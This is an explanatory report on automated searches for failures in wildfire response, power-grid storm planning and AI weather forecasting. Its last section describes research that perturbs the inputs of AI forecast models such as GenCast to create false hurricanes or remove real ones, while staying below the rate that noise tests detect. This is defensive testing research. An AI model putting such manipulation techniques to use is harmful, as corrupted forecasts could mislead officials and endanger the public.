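NASA researchers have tested many more failures, but in firefighting rather than evacuation. In *Supporting Hazard Analysis for Wildfire Response Using fmdtools and MIKA*, Andrade, Hulse and colleagues (2022) began by using language-processing software to find hazards in past incident reports. One of their three datasets contained 44,363 situation reports from 8,991 incidents. Among hazards in the operating environment, evacuations had the highest risk rating. Testers could choose scenario parameters the same way, although the method only finds hazards that somebody has already reported.

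The team then simulated a fire on a map two kilometres square, with crews digging firelines around it and aircraft dropping retardant to slow it. They introduced faults such as crashed aircraft, broken tools and lost communications, and separately varied the wind, the smoke, how easily the ground burned and the number of ignition points. They also compared the current response with versions that had instant communications, surveillance drones or both.

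With smoke and three ignition points, the fire escaped on 98 of 100 random maps under the present response and on 53 with both improvements. Drones alone did not always help. When the wind changed and the ground became less flammable, the fire escaped on 30 maps with drones and 27 without. That difference could be chance, but the team suggests a plausible cause for a similar result elsewhere in the study, where detailed information that arrives late can send crews into danger. When communications failed widely for over two hours, the improved response was also worse at containing fires than the present response was without faults. Late or missing data would therefore be an important disturbance to include when testing an evacuation tool.

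These tests used settings chosen in advance, not in response to earlier results. The winds were also mild, at most 16 km/h, because a stronger wind would have carried the fire off the small map too quickly. Andrade, Spirakis and colleagues say in an earlier paper, *The System Modeling and Analysis of Resiliency in STEReO*, that the same model is less accurate in high winds. A weather station near Paradise recorded gusts of 84 km/h a few hours before the Camp Fire. A search for failures in this simulator would naturally move towards strong winds, where its results are least reliable.

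NASA has used automated search on its wildfire model to improve the response. *Wildfire Response Model* reports that moving the air base cut the average area burned from 8 to 5 per cent of the map over 50 fire scenarios. A search for failures would instead keep the base fixed and look for fires that the response fails to contain.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an automated search for failures in a tool that recommends wildfire evacuations or directs firefighting. Some tests of such tools are far simpler. *EscapeWildFire* (2021) tested a phone app that guides people away from a fire. Passers-by were asked to follow the app during one simulated fire near Nicosia, Cyprus, and fill in a questionnaire.

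### An invented evacuation

The following town, fire and tool are invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A fire starts 24 km from a town and moves straight towards it at a tenth of the wind speed. If the wind blows at $w$ km/h, the fire arrives after

$$\frac{24}{w/10} = \frac{240}{w} \text{ hours}.$$

The forecast wind is 30 km/h, so the tool predicts that the fire will arrive in 8 hours. It orders an evacuation once the predicted arrival is 6 hours away or less, so in this case it waits 2 hours.

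The residents have 12,000 vehicles, about as many as in the Mill Valley simulation. The roads carry 3,000 vehicles an hour, so clearing the town takes 4 hours. If one road is closed throughout the evacuation, capacity falls to 2,000 vehicles an hour and clearing the town takes 6 hours. The 6-hour rule therefore looks cautious, since it allows enough time even with a road closed, provided the forecast is right.

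A failure occurs if the fire reaches the town before the last vehicle leaves. With $c$ as the clearing time in hours, the failure margin is

$$m = \frac{240}{w} - (2 + c).$$

With all roads open, the last vehicle leaves after $2 + 4 = 6$ hours. The tool fails if $240/w < 6$, which happens when the wind is above 40 km/h. With one road closed, the last vehicle leaves after 8 hours and the tool fails in any wind above 30 km/h, so a forecast that is only slightly too low is enough to make it fail.

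An immediate order would save the 2 hours of waiting. With the roads open, it would succeed if $240/w$ is at least 4, which means in winds up to 60 km/h. With one road closed, it would succeed in winds up to 40 km/h.

| | All roads open | One road closed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear the town | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| The tool fails in winds | above 40 km/h | above 30 km/h |
| An immediate order succeeds in winds | up to 60 km/h | up to 40 km/h |
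| Failures an immediate order would avoid | above 40 and up to 60 km/h | above 30 and up to 40 km/h |

Cova and colleagues' index gives the same division. In a 45 km/h wind with the roads open, the fire arrives after 5 hours and 20 minutes. The index is −0.25 when the fire starts, so residents have enough time. When the tool gives the order two hours later, the index is 0.2, so the wait has made the scenario dire. If the wind is so strong that even an immediate order would not get everyone out, the scenario is dire from the start, much as no driving decision could prevent some of the car crashes.

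In this example, the tool would prevent every avoidable failure in the table if it continuously replaced the forecast with the measured wind. It would then order the evacuation when 6 hours actually remained, or immediately if less time was left. This is better than ordering everyone out as soon as any fire starts, which would cause needless evacuations. Real winds change after the order goes out, so the remedy would work less well in practice.

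### Following the time margin

A tester normally sees only the margin from each simulated run, not the formula behind it. The search can start from the forecast wind with the roads open and consider two changes: raising the wind by 5 km/h or closing a road. These are the margins it would find, in hours:

| Wind | All roads open | One road closed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 35 km/h | 0.86 | −1.14 |
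| 40 km/h | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 45 km/h | −0.67 | −2.67 |

Closing the road initially reduces the margin more than raising the wind speed does, so the search closes the road first. It then raises the wind speed to 35 km/h and finds a failure. If the search keeps lowering the margin from there, it will keep raising the wind speed with the road closed and never find the failures that occur with every road open.

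The simplest way to find the second failure mode is to search again with the roads fixed open. As wind speed increases, the margin falls from 2 hours to 0.86 hours, then to zero, and is negative at 45 km/h. Testing winds between 40 and 45 km/h can then narrow down where failures begin. With more parameters, trying every combination of closures separately would take too long. A bonus for differing from earlier failures, like the one in the crosswalk tests, could instead direct the search towards new modes.

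Each failing scenario needs a second run with an immediate evacuation order to show whether the failure was avoidable. At 35 km/h with a road closed, the immediate order raises the margin from −1.14 to 0.86 hours, so the failure was avoidable. At 45 km/h, the margin rises only from −2.67 to −0.67 hours, which still leaves residents with too little time. A search that only minimises the margin therefore favours the scenarios that reveal least about the tool's timing. To prevent this, the tester can count a scenario as a failure only if the immediate order succeeds. The margin also doesn't show which failure mode is more likely.

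With only wind and one road to vary, a tester could try every combination or do the sums by hand. Guidance becomes useful when there are many more parameters, such as when the road closes and how many residents miss the warning. Suppose the road closes $h$ hours after the order, with $h$ no more than 4. By then $3{,}000h$ vehicles have left, and the rest leave at 2,000 an hour, so clearing the town takes

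$$h + \frac{12{,}000 - 3{,}000h}{2{,}000} = 6 - \frac{h}{2} \text{ hours}.$$

The search can follow this formula smoothly towards earlier closures, which will lead to the start of the evacuation as the worst time for the exit to close. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the worst time was hours later, because drivers already heading for the exit had to turn back. The invented example has no such drivers, so even a perfect search of it would give the wrong closing time as the most dangerous.

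## Power grids in storms: sampling many failures instead of the single worst

Before a storm, the operator of a power grid must decide which power stations to run, how much electricity each should produce, and where repair crews should wait. Software works out much of this plan, because large power stations can take hours to start and each choice affects the others. During the storm, the operator adjusts the stations' output as lines fail and sends crews to repair the damage. If the surviving lines can't carry enough power, the operator cuts off some customers to protect the rest, a step engineers call load shedding.

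Failure is easier to define for a power grid than for an evacuation. A program can check whether a line or power station exceeds its limit, whether the voltage leaves its safe range, and how much demand goes unserved. But a storm can cause these failures in many ways. A grid with 120 lines has about 190 million possible sets of five outages, and a plan that works for the worst set may still fail for many others.

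### Demand patterns that overload a grid

Police can direct cars down a chosen road, but an operator can't choose the route that electricity takes. In a common simplified model, the flow between two buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect, is

$$f_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{X_{ij}},$$

where $\theta$ describes the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus and $X_{ij}$ is how strongly the line opposes the current. The flows must satisfy this equation on every line at once, so a change in one town can overload a line somewhere else.

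Suppose a power station supplies two towns along separate lines, and a third line joins the towns. If all three lines have the same reactance $X$, the joining line carries a third of the difference between the towns' demands. When each town uses 90 megawatts (MW), the joining line carries nothing. If demand in one town falls to 30 MW, the line carries 20 MW. If its limit is 10 MW, the operator must either disconnect it or cut off 30 MW of demand in the busier town. If the operator cuts off demand, a fall in demand has led to a power cut, so a tester can't assume that the highest demand is the most dangerous.

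Chertkov, Pan and Stepanov (2010), in *Predicting Failures in Power Grids*, use a similar three-bus grid to explain why some of the failures they found involved lower demand than usual. They were looking for the most likely pattern of demand that makes load shedding unavoidable. Their disturbance model lets demand at each bus vary independently around its average $\bar{d}_i$, following a normal distribution whose width is proportional to that average. The most likely failure is then the failing pattern with the smallest value of

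$$\sum_i \left( \frac{d_i}{\bar{d}_i} - 1 \right)^2.$$

Their search moves a cluster of trial patterns towards higher probability until the cluster shrinks to a single point on the boundary of failure. That point may be the most likely failure only among similar ones, so they repeated the search from many random starts.

In a model of Guam's grid with 103 buses, 100 searches found only eight distinct failures. In the most common ones, demand was far from average at only one or two buses. Three buses accounted for 86 of the 100 results, and one of them for 43. After Chertkov and colleagues halved the average demand at five problem buses, the most likely failures were less probable than before and occurred at other buses. An operator could repeat this to work through a grid's weak points in order.

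The Guam model had no data on the power stations' capacity, so it placed no limit on it. Eighteen of its lines were already at their limits on an average day, which may be why a change at a single bus was enough to cause a failure. On a standard test grid with 73 buses, 50 searches found more than 20 distinct failures. These were less concentrated than the Guam failures, although the most likely one still centred on two buses. Chertkov and colleagues warn that real demand is not independent from place to place, because customers share the same weather. A cold night that raises demand everywhere is far more likely than their model implies.

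### The worst set of outages

Storms knock out power lines, so the search has to choose which lines to remove. The N-k problem is to find the $k$ lines, out of $N$, whose loss does the most damage. Researchers first formulated it for terrorist attacks (Sundar, Coffrin and colleagues, 2017, *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems*). An imagined attacker removes $k$ lines, and the operator then responds in the way that leaves the least demand unserved. The attacker looks for the set of outages $x$ that maximizes $L(x)$, the demand still unserved after the operator responds.

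A storm doesn't choose its targets, so the most damaging set may be one that almost never occurs. Sundar and colleagues therefore weight the damage by probability:

$$\max_x \; p(x)\,L(x), \qquad p(x) = \prod_{j \in x} p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that line $j$ fails. A set with a 1 per cent probability that leaves 500 MW unserved scores 5, while a set with a 0.01 per cent probability that leaves 2,000 MW unserved scores 0.2.

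On two small grids, a check of every set of two, three and four outages confirmed that the search had found the best set each time. On the 73-bus grid, the highest score was 28.8 for two outages, 19.2 for three, 21.0 for four and only 0.5 for ten, because the probability of so many failures together is tiny. The method also worked on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses. Some of those searches reached the 24-hour time limit, but their scores were within 6 per cent of the best possible under the simplified equations.

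The score can be a poor guide to a severe storm. In one experiment, Sundar and colleagues raised the failure probabilities of 117 lines in California to simulate a severe event on the coast. At the highest setting, each line had at least a 60 per cent chance of failing, so at least 70 would fail on average. But the search considered sets of at most 15 lines and calculated the damage as if every other line survived, which would almost never happen in such a storm.

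Another reason not to use this score directly to test software is that $L(x)$ assumes the best possible response, so a high value indicates a weak grid rather than a bad decision. To measure the avoidable part of a dispatch program's failure, a tester could run the program on the same outages and subtract $L(x)$ from the demand it leaves unserved.

### Why a plan can look safer than it is

An operator who finds a damaging outage will want to change the plan and search again. Adversarial optimisation automates this by alternately changing the outages to do more damage and changing the plan to reduce it. In *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, Dawson and Fan (2023) tested the method on a 14-bus grid with 20 lines and a 57-bus grid with 80 lines. The plan set each power station's output and voltage, and the method optimised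 ten sets of outages against it.

On the 14-bus grid, the plan eventually coped with all ten sets of outages that the search had predicted, so an operator would have thought it secure. But when Dawson and Fan tested it on a million random sets, 17.7 per cent of them broke a voltage or power limit. This figure doesn't estimate how often a real grid would fail, because their disturbance model gives each line a 5 per cent probability of failing, which causes many more outages than on an ordinary day.

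Part of the reason is that the search for outages was local. It made small changes that increased the damage and stopped when it found none, even if a very different set of outages would have been far worse. The other part is that the plan adapted to the particular ten outages it faced and may not have handled others as well. The two steps can reach a point where neither can improve by a small change, so the plan looks safe even though it may not be.

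### Sampling failures by probability and severity

Dawson and Fan's remedy is to draw many failures at random, with a preference for those that are likely, severe or both. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, describe the general method and apply it to robots and aircraft as well as power grids. For a plan $a$ and a set of outages $x$, they sample from the distribution

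$$q(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, e^{S(a,x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the disturbance model and $S(a,x)$ is the severity, which combines the cost of generating electricity with a large penalty for breaking limits. The number of failed lines is not fixed. A set with many outages has a low $p(x)$, so it appears often only if it is severe enough to compensate.

Suppose one line fails with probability 0.05 and severity 2, while two lines fail together with probability 0.0025 and severity 6. Their weights are $0.05 \times e^2 \approx 0.37$ and $0.0025 \times e^6 \approx 1.01$, so the double outage appears nearly three times as often in the sample. This ratio depends on the units of severity, just as the aircraft tests depended on the units of miss distance. If the units were ten times larger, the severities would be 0.2 and 0.6, and the single outage would appear about 13 times as often as the double one.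 Estimating the failure probability also requires correcting for the weighting.

Nobody can list every set of outages and calculate its weight, so Dawson and Fan use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This is a family of methods that wander through the possible scenarios and, in the long run, visit each one in proportion to its weight. Their version treats the condition of each line as a continuous number, so that a line can be partly impaired. From the current scenario $x$, it proposes a new one,

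$$x' = x + \tau \nabla \log q(x \mid a) + \sqrt{2\tau}\,\varepsilon.$$

The middle term moves the scenario in the direction that raises its weight fastest, and $\tau$ sets the size of the step. The last term adds random noise, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The algorithm then calculates the ratio of the new scenario's weight to the current one's, adjusted because a move can be more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. If the adjusted ratio is at least one, the algorithm accepts the new scenario. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio, or else keeps the current scenario. Because it uses only the ratio, the algorithm doesn't need the total weight of all scenarios.

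A local search stops at the first peak it reaches. The noise in this method can move the search from one peak to another, so one run can find several kinds of failure. It may not do so in the time available, because the method can be slow to move between very different failures, as Dawson and Fan acknowledge. This is one reason they run several chains from different starting points.

For black-box tools that don't allow gradients, Dawson and Fan offer a version that moves by noise alone. In their tests, the gradient version needed less than half as many rounds, but computing gradients typically made the program take two to three times as long. The time saved may therefore be small on easy problems, but it was larger on problems with many parameters.

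### Alternating between failures and repairs

The full method keeps a population of plans and a population of outages, ten of each in the grid tests. It starts with random plans and with outages drawn from the disturbance model. In each round, it first samples new plans, favouring those with low average severity across the current outages. It then picks the best plan and samples new outages that are likely and severe for that plan. After 90 rounds, ten rounds of ordinary gradient search refine the result.

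This closely resembles adversarial optimisation but differs mainly in adding randomness to both steps. The outages spread over many kinds of failure instead of each settling on the nearest one, so a plan that handles all of them is less likely to have a hidden weakness.

On the 14-bus grid, none of a million random outages was worse than the worst one the method had predicted, a double failure in which one line was lost completely and another partly. If the disturbance model is right, this gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three in a million outages are worse. The new plan still broke limits in some of the random tests, but violations were nine times rarer than under the old plan for single-line outages and seven times rarer for double outages. The new plan was more expensive on average because it kept more in reserve.

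Planning for random outages was not enough either. In Dawson and Fan's wider comparison, a method that did this also appeared to repair every known failure, while many others remained. But results varied by task, and adversarial optimisation did find useful failures when one team of simulated robots searched for another that was hiding. Planning for random cases sometimes gave the lowest average cost, and Dawson and Fan suggest mixing random cases with sampled failures when repairing a plan.

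Both grids are small, and the larger one took 24 minutes, ten times as long as the smaller. Dawson and Fan mention placing repair crews before a hurricane as a possible use but did not test it. A crew is either at a depot or not, so the method has no gradient to follow from one depot to the next. It would need to combine gradients for the continuous choices with plain random moves for the crews.

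### Limiting the worst case to what the data support

The disturbance model in these tests gives each line the same 5 per cent chance of failure and does not represent any particular storm. In *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Data-Driven Uncertainty for Enhancing Distribution System Resilience*, Chen, Zhu and Sioshansi (2025) still plan for the worst case, but they consider only outages that past storms make credible. Their method does not need a full probability distribution.

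The researchers first train a model to predict outages in each region from the weather and local conditions. They then measure its errors on storms it has not seen, and set a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of those errors, such as 95 per cent. This technique, called conformal prediction, gives a range for each region and another for the total. Suppose the model predicts 100 outages in one region, with a margin of 50, and 200 in another, with a margin of 80. The separate ranges would allow up to $150 + 280 = 430$ outages, but if the predicted total of 300 has a margin of 70, its range rules out anything above 370.

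Within these ranges, the planner solves a problem with three stages:

$$\min_{a}\; \max_{u}\; \min_{b}\; \sum_i h_i\, u_i\, (1-a_i)(1-b_i).$$

Before the storm, the operator chooses which regions to protect ($a_i = 1$), for example by burying lines. The storm then causes the worst credible outages $u_i$, and the operator sends crews to the regions where they help most ($b_i = 1$). Each outage causes damage $h_i$. The model assumes that protection or a single crew removes all the damage in a region, which is very optimistic for an area as large as a county.

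The case study used the 14 counties of Massachusetts and three snowstorms that struck within 15 days in 2018. Chen and colleagues used the first two storms to develop their plan and tested it on the third, with three crews available. Their plan had the lowest cost in the worst credible case, but only about 1 per cent below the next best. In the actual third storm, it cost 13 times as much as a simple plan based on average past outages. They point out that the third storm was unusually mild and that one storm can't show how a plan performs over many years. For the same reason, this test can't show that the extra caution is worthwhile.

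The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the next storm will resemble the earlier ones, and there were only two of them. Each range can also be wrong, and there are 15 ranges, one for each of the 14 counties and one for the total. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, the guaranteed minimum for all 15 being right together is only 25 per cent, though the true figure will usually be higher. A tester who searches only inside the ranges could miss a real failure just outside them.

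### Lines that fail together

Sundar and colleagues treat line failures as independent, and argue that this is reasonable for a given storm. But before the storm, nobody knows exactly how strong the wind will be at each line. If the eye of a hurricane passes closer to the coast than forecast, the wind will be stronger than expected at hundreds of lines at once.

The probability that many lines fail in the same storm depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose each of 100 lines has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the probability that 30 or more fail is about one in 40 million. Now suppose the storm has an 80 per cent chance of missing, in which case no line fails, and a 20 per cent chance of hitting, in which case each line independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing. Each line's overall chance of failing is still 10 per cent, but the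 probability that 30 or more fail is about one in five.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control*, build this dependence into a simulation of Hurricane Harvey striking a synthetic Texas grid with 2,749 lines. They start with the forecast errors in seven features of the hurricane, such as its position, speed and central pressure, and calculate how each error would change the wind at every section of line. This tells them which sections are likely to have stronger winds at the same time. They then draw winds for all the sections together and decide whether each section fails, using the probability

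$$P(\text{failure} \mid w) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{\ln w - \ln w_0}{\beta} \right).$$

Here $w$ is the wind speed, $w_0$ is the speed at which a section has a 50% chance of failing, $\beta$ sets how gradually the risk rises, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They generated 10,000 scenarios in this way and another 10,000 with independent failures. The average number of failed lines was almost the same, but the first set contained many more scenarios in which a very large number of lines failed. An operator who checked only whether the averages matched past storms would miss this difference. Generating scenarios in this way adds less than 25 seconds to a run of about 100 seconds.

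Li and colleagues then used the scenarios to decide which power stations to run, and tested each plan on 100 scenarios ranging from mild to severe. The costs below are scaled so that 100 is the cost of a standard plan, which assumes no line failures but keeps 10 per cent of capacity in reserve.

| Basis of the plan | Total cost | Cost of cutting off customers |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, 10% reserve | 100 | 100 |
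| No failures, 20% reserve | 98 | 95 |
| Ten random scenarios | 92 | 89 |
| Ten scenarios with the most failed lines | 118 | 134 |

The plan for the worst scenarios cut off the most customers on average. It shut down power stations near the coast on the assumption that the lines around them would fail. When those lines survived, customers went without power because the stations were off. In the most severe scenarios, the same plan was close to the best possible. An operator therefore has to decide how much extra loss to accept in ordinary hurricanes to be ready for an extreme one.

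Plans based on independent failures never gave that protection. Even the ten worst scenarios with independent failures were too mild to prepare the grid for the most severe tests. Those tests came from the scenarios with dependent failures, so Li and colleagues assumed that dependence is real. Their experiment measures how much protection a plan loses by ignoring dependence if failures really are dependent. Comparing both sets of scenarios with damage from actual hurricanes would be a stronger test.

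### Working out which lines a storm broke

Such a comparison is difficult because utilities seldom publish which lines failed. Public US records give the number of customers without power in each county every 15 minutes, and another database lists the counties each storm affected. *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (Ji, Khanpour and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from these records to sets of high-voltage lines whose loss would explain them.

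This is a search of the same kind as the worst-outage search, with a different goal. A simulator removes a set of lines $x$, and the operator responds in the way that cuts off as few customers as possible. The search then compares the unserved demand $L_c(x)$ in each county with the recorded amount $\hat{L}_c$, and tries to minimise

$$E(x) = \sum_c \left( L_c(x) - \hat{L}_c \right)^2.$$

The score also includes counties that kept their power, so a set of outages that blacks out one of them does badly. Only lines with at least one end in a county the storm affected can fail.

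Trying every set of line failures is impossible, so Ji and colleagues first let each line be partly out of service. A line's state $s_j$ runs from almost 0 (out) to 1 (working), and lowering it reduces both how easily the line conducts and how much power it may carry. The search calculates how a small change in each line's state would alter the unserved demand in every county, then adjusts all the lines together to reduce the error.

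The search would never move if it started from an intact grid. A healthy grid has spare capacity, so weakening any line slightly cuts off nobody and gives the search no direction to follow. This is the problem of the flat failure margin again. Ji and colleagues solve it by starting each line close to the point where its limit begins to matter, so that small changes affect customers. For example, a line that normally runs at 40 per cent of its capacity starts with $s_j$ at about 0.4.

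The last step turns partly failed lines into complete outages. Each line gets a probability of failure equal to

$$\frac{s_j^{\text{start}} - s_j^{\text{end}}}{s_j^{\text{start}}},$$

or zero if its state rose. A line that went from 0.4 to 0.1 has a probability of 75 per cent. A lightly used line that started at 0.1 and stayed there has a probability of zero, because its low value came from the starting point and not from the records. The program takes the lines with the highest probabilities, draws 75 random sets from them, simulates each set and keeps the five that fit best. It does all this from five different starting points and merges the results into one ranked list.

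Ji and colleagues tested the method on three grids from which they had removed known lines. The unexplained share is the error $E$ of the best set divided by the error when no lines fail.

| Grid | Lines that could fail | Lines removed | Lines in the best set | Correct lines found | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 buses | 71 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 300 buses | 202 | 27 | 34 | 6 | 1.4% |
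| 240 buses | 205 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 4.5% |

The best sets closely reproduced the regional records but contained few of the lines that had failed. On the 240-bus grid, the best set explained more than 95 per cent of the pattern but included none of those lines.

### Why many sets fit one storm

A town at the end of a chain of three lines loses power if one or more of them fail, so seven different sets of outages have the same effect on the town. Elsewhere, a line with enough spare capacity around it can fail without anyone losing power, so adding it to a set of outages doesn't change the record. The 73-bus grid has $2^{71}$, or more than two billion trillion, possible sets of outages, while the record consists of three numbers, one for each region. On the 240-bus grid, only two of the 13 regions lost any power.

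The records still contain some information. When Ji and colleagues randomly shuffled the search's results among the lines, the best set on the 300-bus grid left 60 per cent of the pattern unexplained, compared with 7 per cent without shuffling. Lines that appear in many of the best sets may also be more likely to have failed. On the 73-bus grid, two lines appeared in all five top sets, and both had failed. The result for the 240-bus grid suggests that this sign is not reliable.

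The number of candidate lines in the final step also makes a large difference. On the 240-bus grid, the best set left 91 per cent unexplained with 25 candidates, 4.5 per cent with 50, and 73 per cent with all 205. Ji and colleagues recommend trying several values for each storm, which is quick because the main search doesn't need rerunning.

They then applied the method to a storm that hit the central California coast on 24 December 2025, using a synthetic model of the state's grid in which 4,313 lines could fail. The best set contained 33 lines and left 23 per cent of the squared error unexplained, but it accounted for only 43 per cent of the total unserved demand. The squared-error result looks better because squaring gives most of the weight to the counties with the largest losses.

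The input data are doubtful as well. Ji and colleagues estimated lost demand by counting 41.6 kilowatts for each customer without power, which is the sum of the average use of one household, one business and one industrial site. Most customers are households, which use about 0.7 kilowatts each in the same data, so the estimate is probably many times too high. In some counties it exceeded all the demand in the model, and they had to cap it. They also attributed every outage to high-voltage lines, although storms often bring down local ones. The search may therefore have looked for major failures to explain outages that fallen trees caused on local lines.

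For these reasons, the California sets are more useful as a demonstration than as a history of the storm. Ji and colleagues call their sets plausible because they fit the records. Checking that the wind could have broken those lines together would give stronger evidence. They propose giving more weight to lines in strong winds and fitting a sequence of records instead of one moment. For example, if power returns to one county an hour before another, a set in which one line supplies both becomes hard to believe. Sampling winds jointly, as in Li and colleagues' simulation, could supply the missing probabilities.

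Even imperfect sets are useful for testing a program that places repair crews, as long as the tester uses many of them. The five best sets for the California storm had 31 to 40 lines each and together included 86 different lines. A program that does well on the first set may have sent crews to lines that never broke, and the public record can't show whether it did. A utility that tests its own software can avoid this problem because it has detailed records of which lines failed.

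## AI weather and flood forecasts: searching for misleading inputs and for worse weather

Evacuation advisers and grid-planning programs both start from a weather forecast, and AI models now make some of the most accurate ones. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. By September 2026, the model had predicted that year's storm tracks more accurately than the center's own forecasters, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf Coast that October, conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana. The DeepMind model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. This record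 doesn't show that other AI models are as accurate, because they differ in quality, according to Lowry (2026) in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

A wrong forecast can easily lead officials to issue a wrong warning. HURREVAC, the program that helps US officials time hurricane evacuations, takes its storm tracks from the National Hurricane Center. If officials had acted only on the first conventional forecasts of Isaias, Louisiana would have prepared for a storm that hit Florida. Better forecasts also encourage officials to decide earlier. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announces that the company's model can give an extra day of warning, but officials who use that day have to act before there is much other evidence of where the storm is going.

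The same announcement made the model open source, so outside testers can look inside it and search much more efficiently than with the black-box methods used in most of the earlier cases.

### Following the slope of a forecast

A forecast model takes the current state of the atmosphere, stored as a grid of temperatures, winds, pressures and other values, and calculates the state several hours later. It repeats this step, starting each time from the last result, until it reaches the time being forecast. Let $x$ be the starting grid of $n$ values, and let $J(x)$ be one number from the final forecast, such as the wind speed over a city in two days' time.

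A neural network consists of simple operations whose slopes a computer can calculate. Software can therefore work backwards from $J$ through every step of the forecast and find the gradient,

$$\nabla J(x) = \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n} \right).$$

Each entry shows how much a small change in one starting value would change the wind over the city. One backward pass computes all of these effects, while trial and error would take a separate forecast for each of the millions of values in a global grid.

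The search then moves every starting value slightly in the direction that raises $J$:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big( x + \alpha \nabla J(x) \big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\Pi$ scales the total change back whenever it exceeds a limit the tester has chosen. A few dozen repetitions can be enough.

Researchers use this calculation for two different tests. The first tests the forecast model by introducing errors only into the data it receives about the weather. The second changes the weather itself to produce a worse hazard. In that test, the forecast model serves as the simulator, and the system under test is whichever tool has to respond to the hazard.

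### A false hurricane and a missing one

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) ran the first kind of test on GenCast, an earlier model from Google DeepMind. GenCast starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines it 40 times, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere. Repeating the forecast with different noise gives a range of possible outcomes. Calculating slopes through all 40 refinements takes too much computing, so the search used a shortened version with two refinements per step. Imgrund and colleagues then tested the results on the full model, taking the median of five forecasts.

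If $\delta$ is the change to the input and $f$ the forecast, the search solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; A\big( f(x + \delta) \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{mean}(\delta_v) = 0, \;\; \operatorname{sd}(\delta_v) \le \epsilon_v \;\; \text{for each variable } v.$$

The function $A$ describes the false forecast the tester wants. For a false storm over London, for example, the tester sets $A$ to minus the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the area, so the search has to raise the forecast wind speed across the whole area.

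The two constraints keep the changes within ordinary noise. Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so weather centres estimate it by combining observations with their previous short-range forecast. The gap between that forecast and the final estimate is called the background error. Imgrund and colleagues required the changes to average zero for each variable and limited the increase in noise to 0.25 per cent of the background error's standard deviation. They set this limit below the influence of an average weather satellite, one of about a hundred that supply data.

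They drew 100 places from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, gave each a random date in 2022, and tried to make the two-day forecast show a false extreme there. An extreme meant a departure from normal that only about 1 per cent of years exceed.

| | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise needed for a false extreme, on average | 0.08% | 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Average change in the forecast at the 0.25% limit | 111 km/h | 24.6°C | 221 mm in 12 hours |
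| Altered inputs that a statistical test detected | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Places near the equator needed slightly less noise, perhaps because the grid's cells are larger there. Two earlier search methods never reached the extreme level for wind or rain within the limit.

The search could also remove real disasters from forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues altered the input two and a half days before the peak of three past events that GenCast had forecast correctly. In the altered forecast of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and faded before reaching land, which looks like ordinary weather. The search also moved Hurricane Katrina's forecast path away from New Orleans. It removed the European heatwave of 2006 too, but made the forecast too cold, with parts of the North Sea coast at 5 to 10°C in summer, which a forecaster would probably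 question.

The detection test in the table checks whether the input is noisier than usual. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the normal amount of noise never varies and that the defender knows it exactly, an advantage no real weather centre has. The low detection rates still depend on how sensitive the test was. Added noise can only make such a test more likely to go off, so a test that detects 0.2 per cent of altered inputs presumably raises a false alarm on no more than 0.2 per cent of clean ones. A more sensitive setting would catch more altered inputs but raise more false alarms.

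Causing a false warning in practice would be harder than producing this result. The search changed the finished grid, whereas someone interfering with real data could change only the observations used to produce it. The search also needed the model's internal weights. Without them, a search that could only observe an operational system making one forecast every 12 hours would need about 500 days for 1,000 trials. Weather centres also issue new forecasts frequently, so a false storm would have to appear in several successive forecasts before anyone acted on it. The paper describes its changes as equivalent to altering less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which can mislead because the search could alter every value on the grid, each by a tiny amount.

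Comparing the AI forecast with a conventional one is a limited safeguard. As Imgrund and colleagues point out, a centre that makes this check only when the AI model predicts an extreme will never check a forecast that wrongly omits one. Running both models every day would reveal the disagreement, but not which model is right. For Isaias, the AI model disagreed with the conventional ones and was correct.

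### Two other searches for misleading inputs

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, an AI model from the chip company Nvidia. Instead of seeking an extreme in one place, they altered the input until the whole map forecast for the next day resembled the weather four days after that. With no limit on the changes, the altered forecast was closer to this false target than to the true weather, and changing only the temperature near the ground gave similar results. When they confined the changes to part of South America, the forecast there shifted but didn't match the target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between neighbouring areas. The target was also ordinary weather, so this is weaker evidence than GenCast's false extremes.

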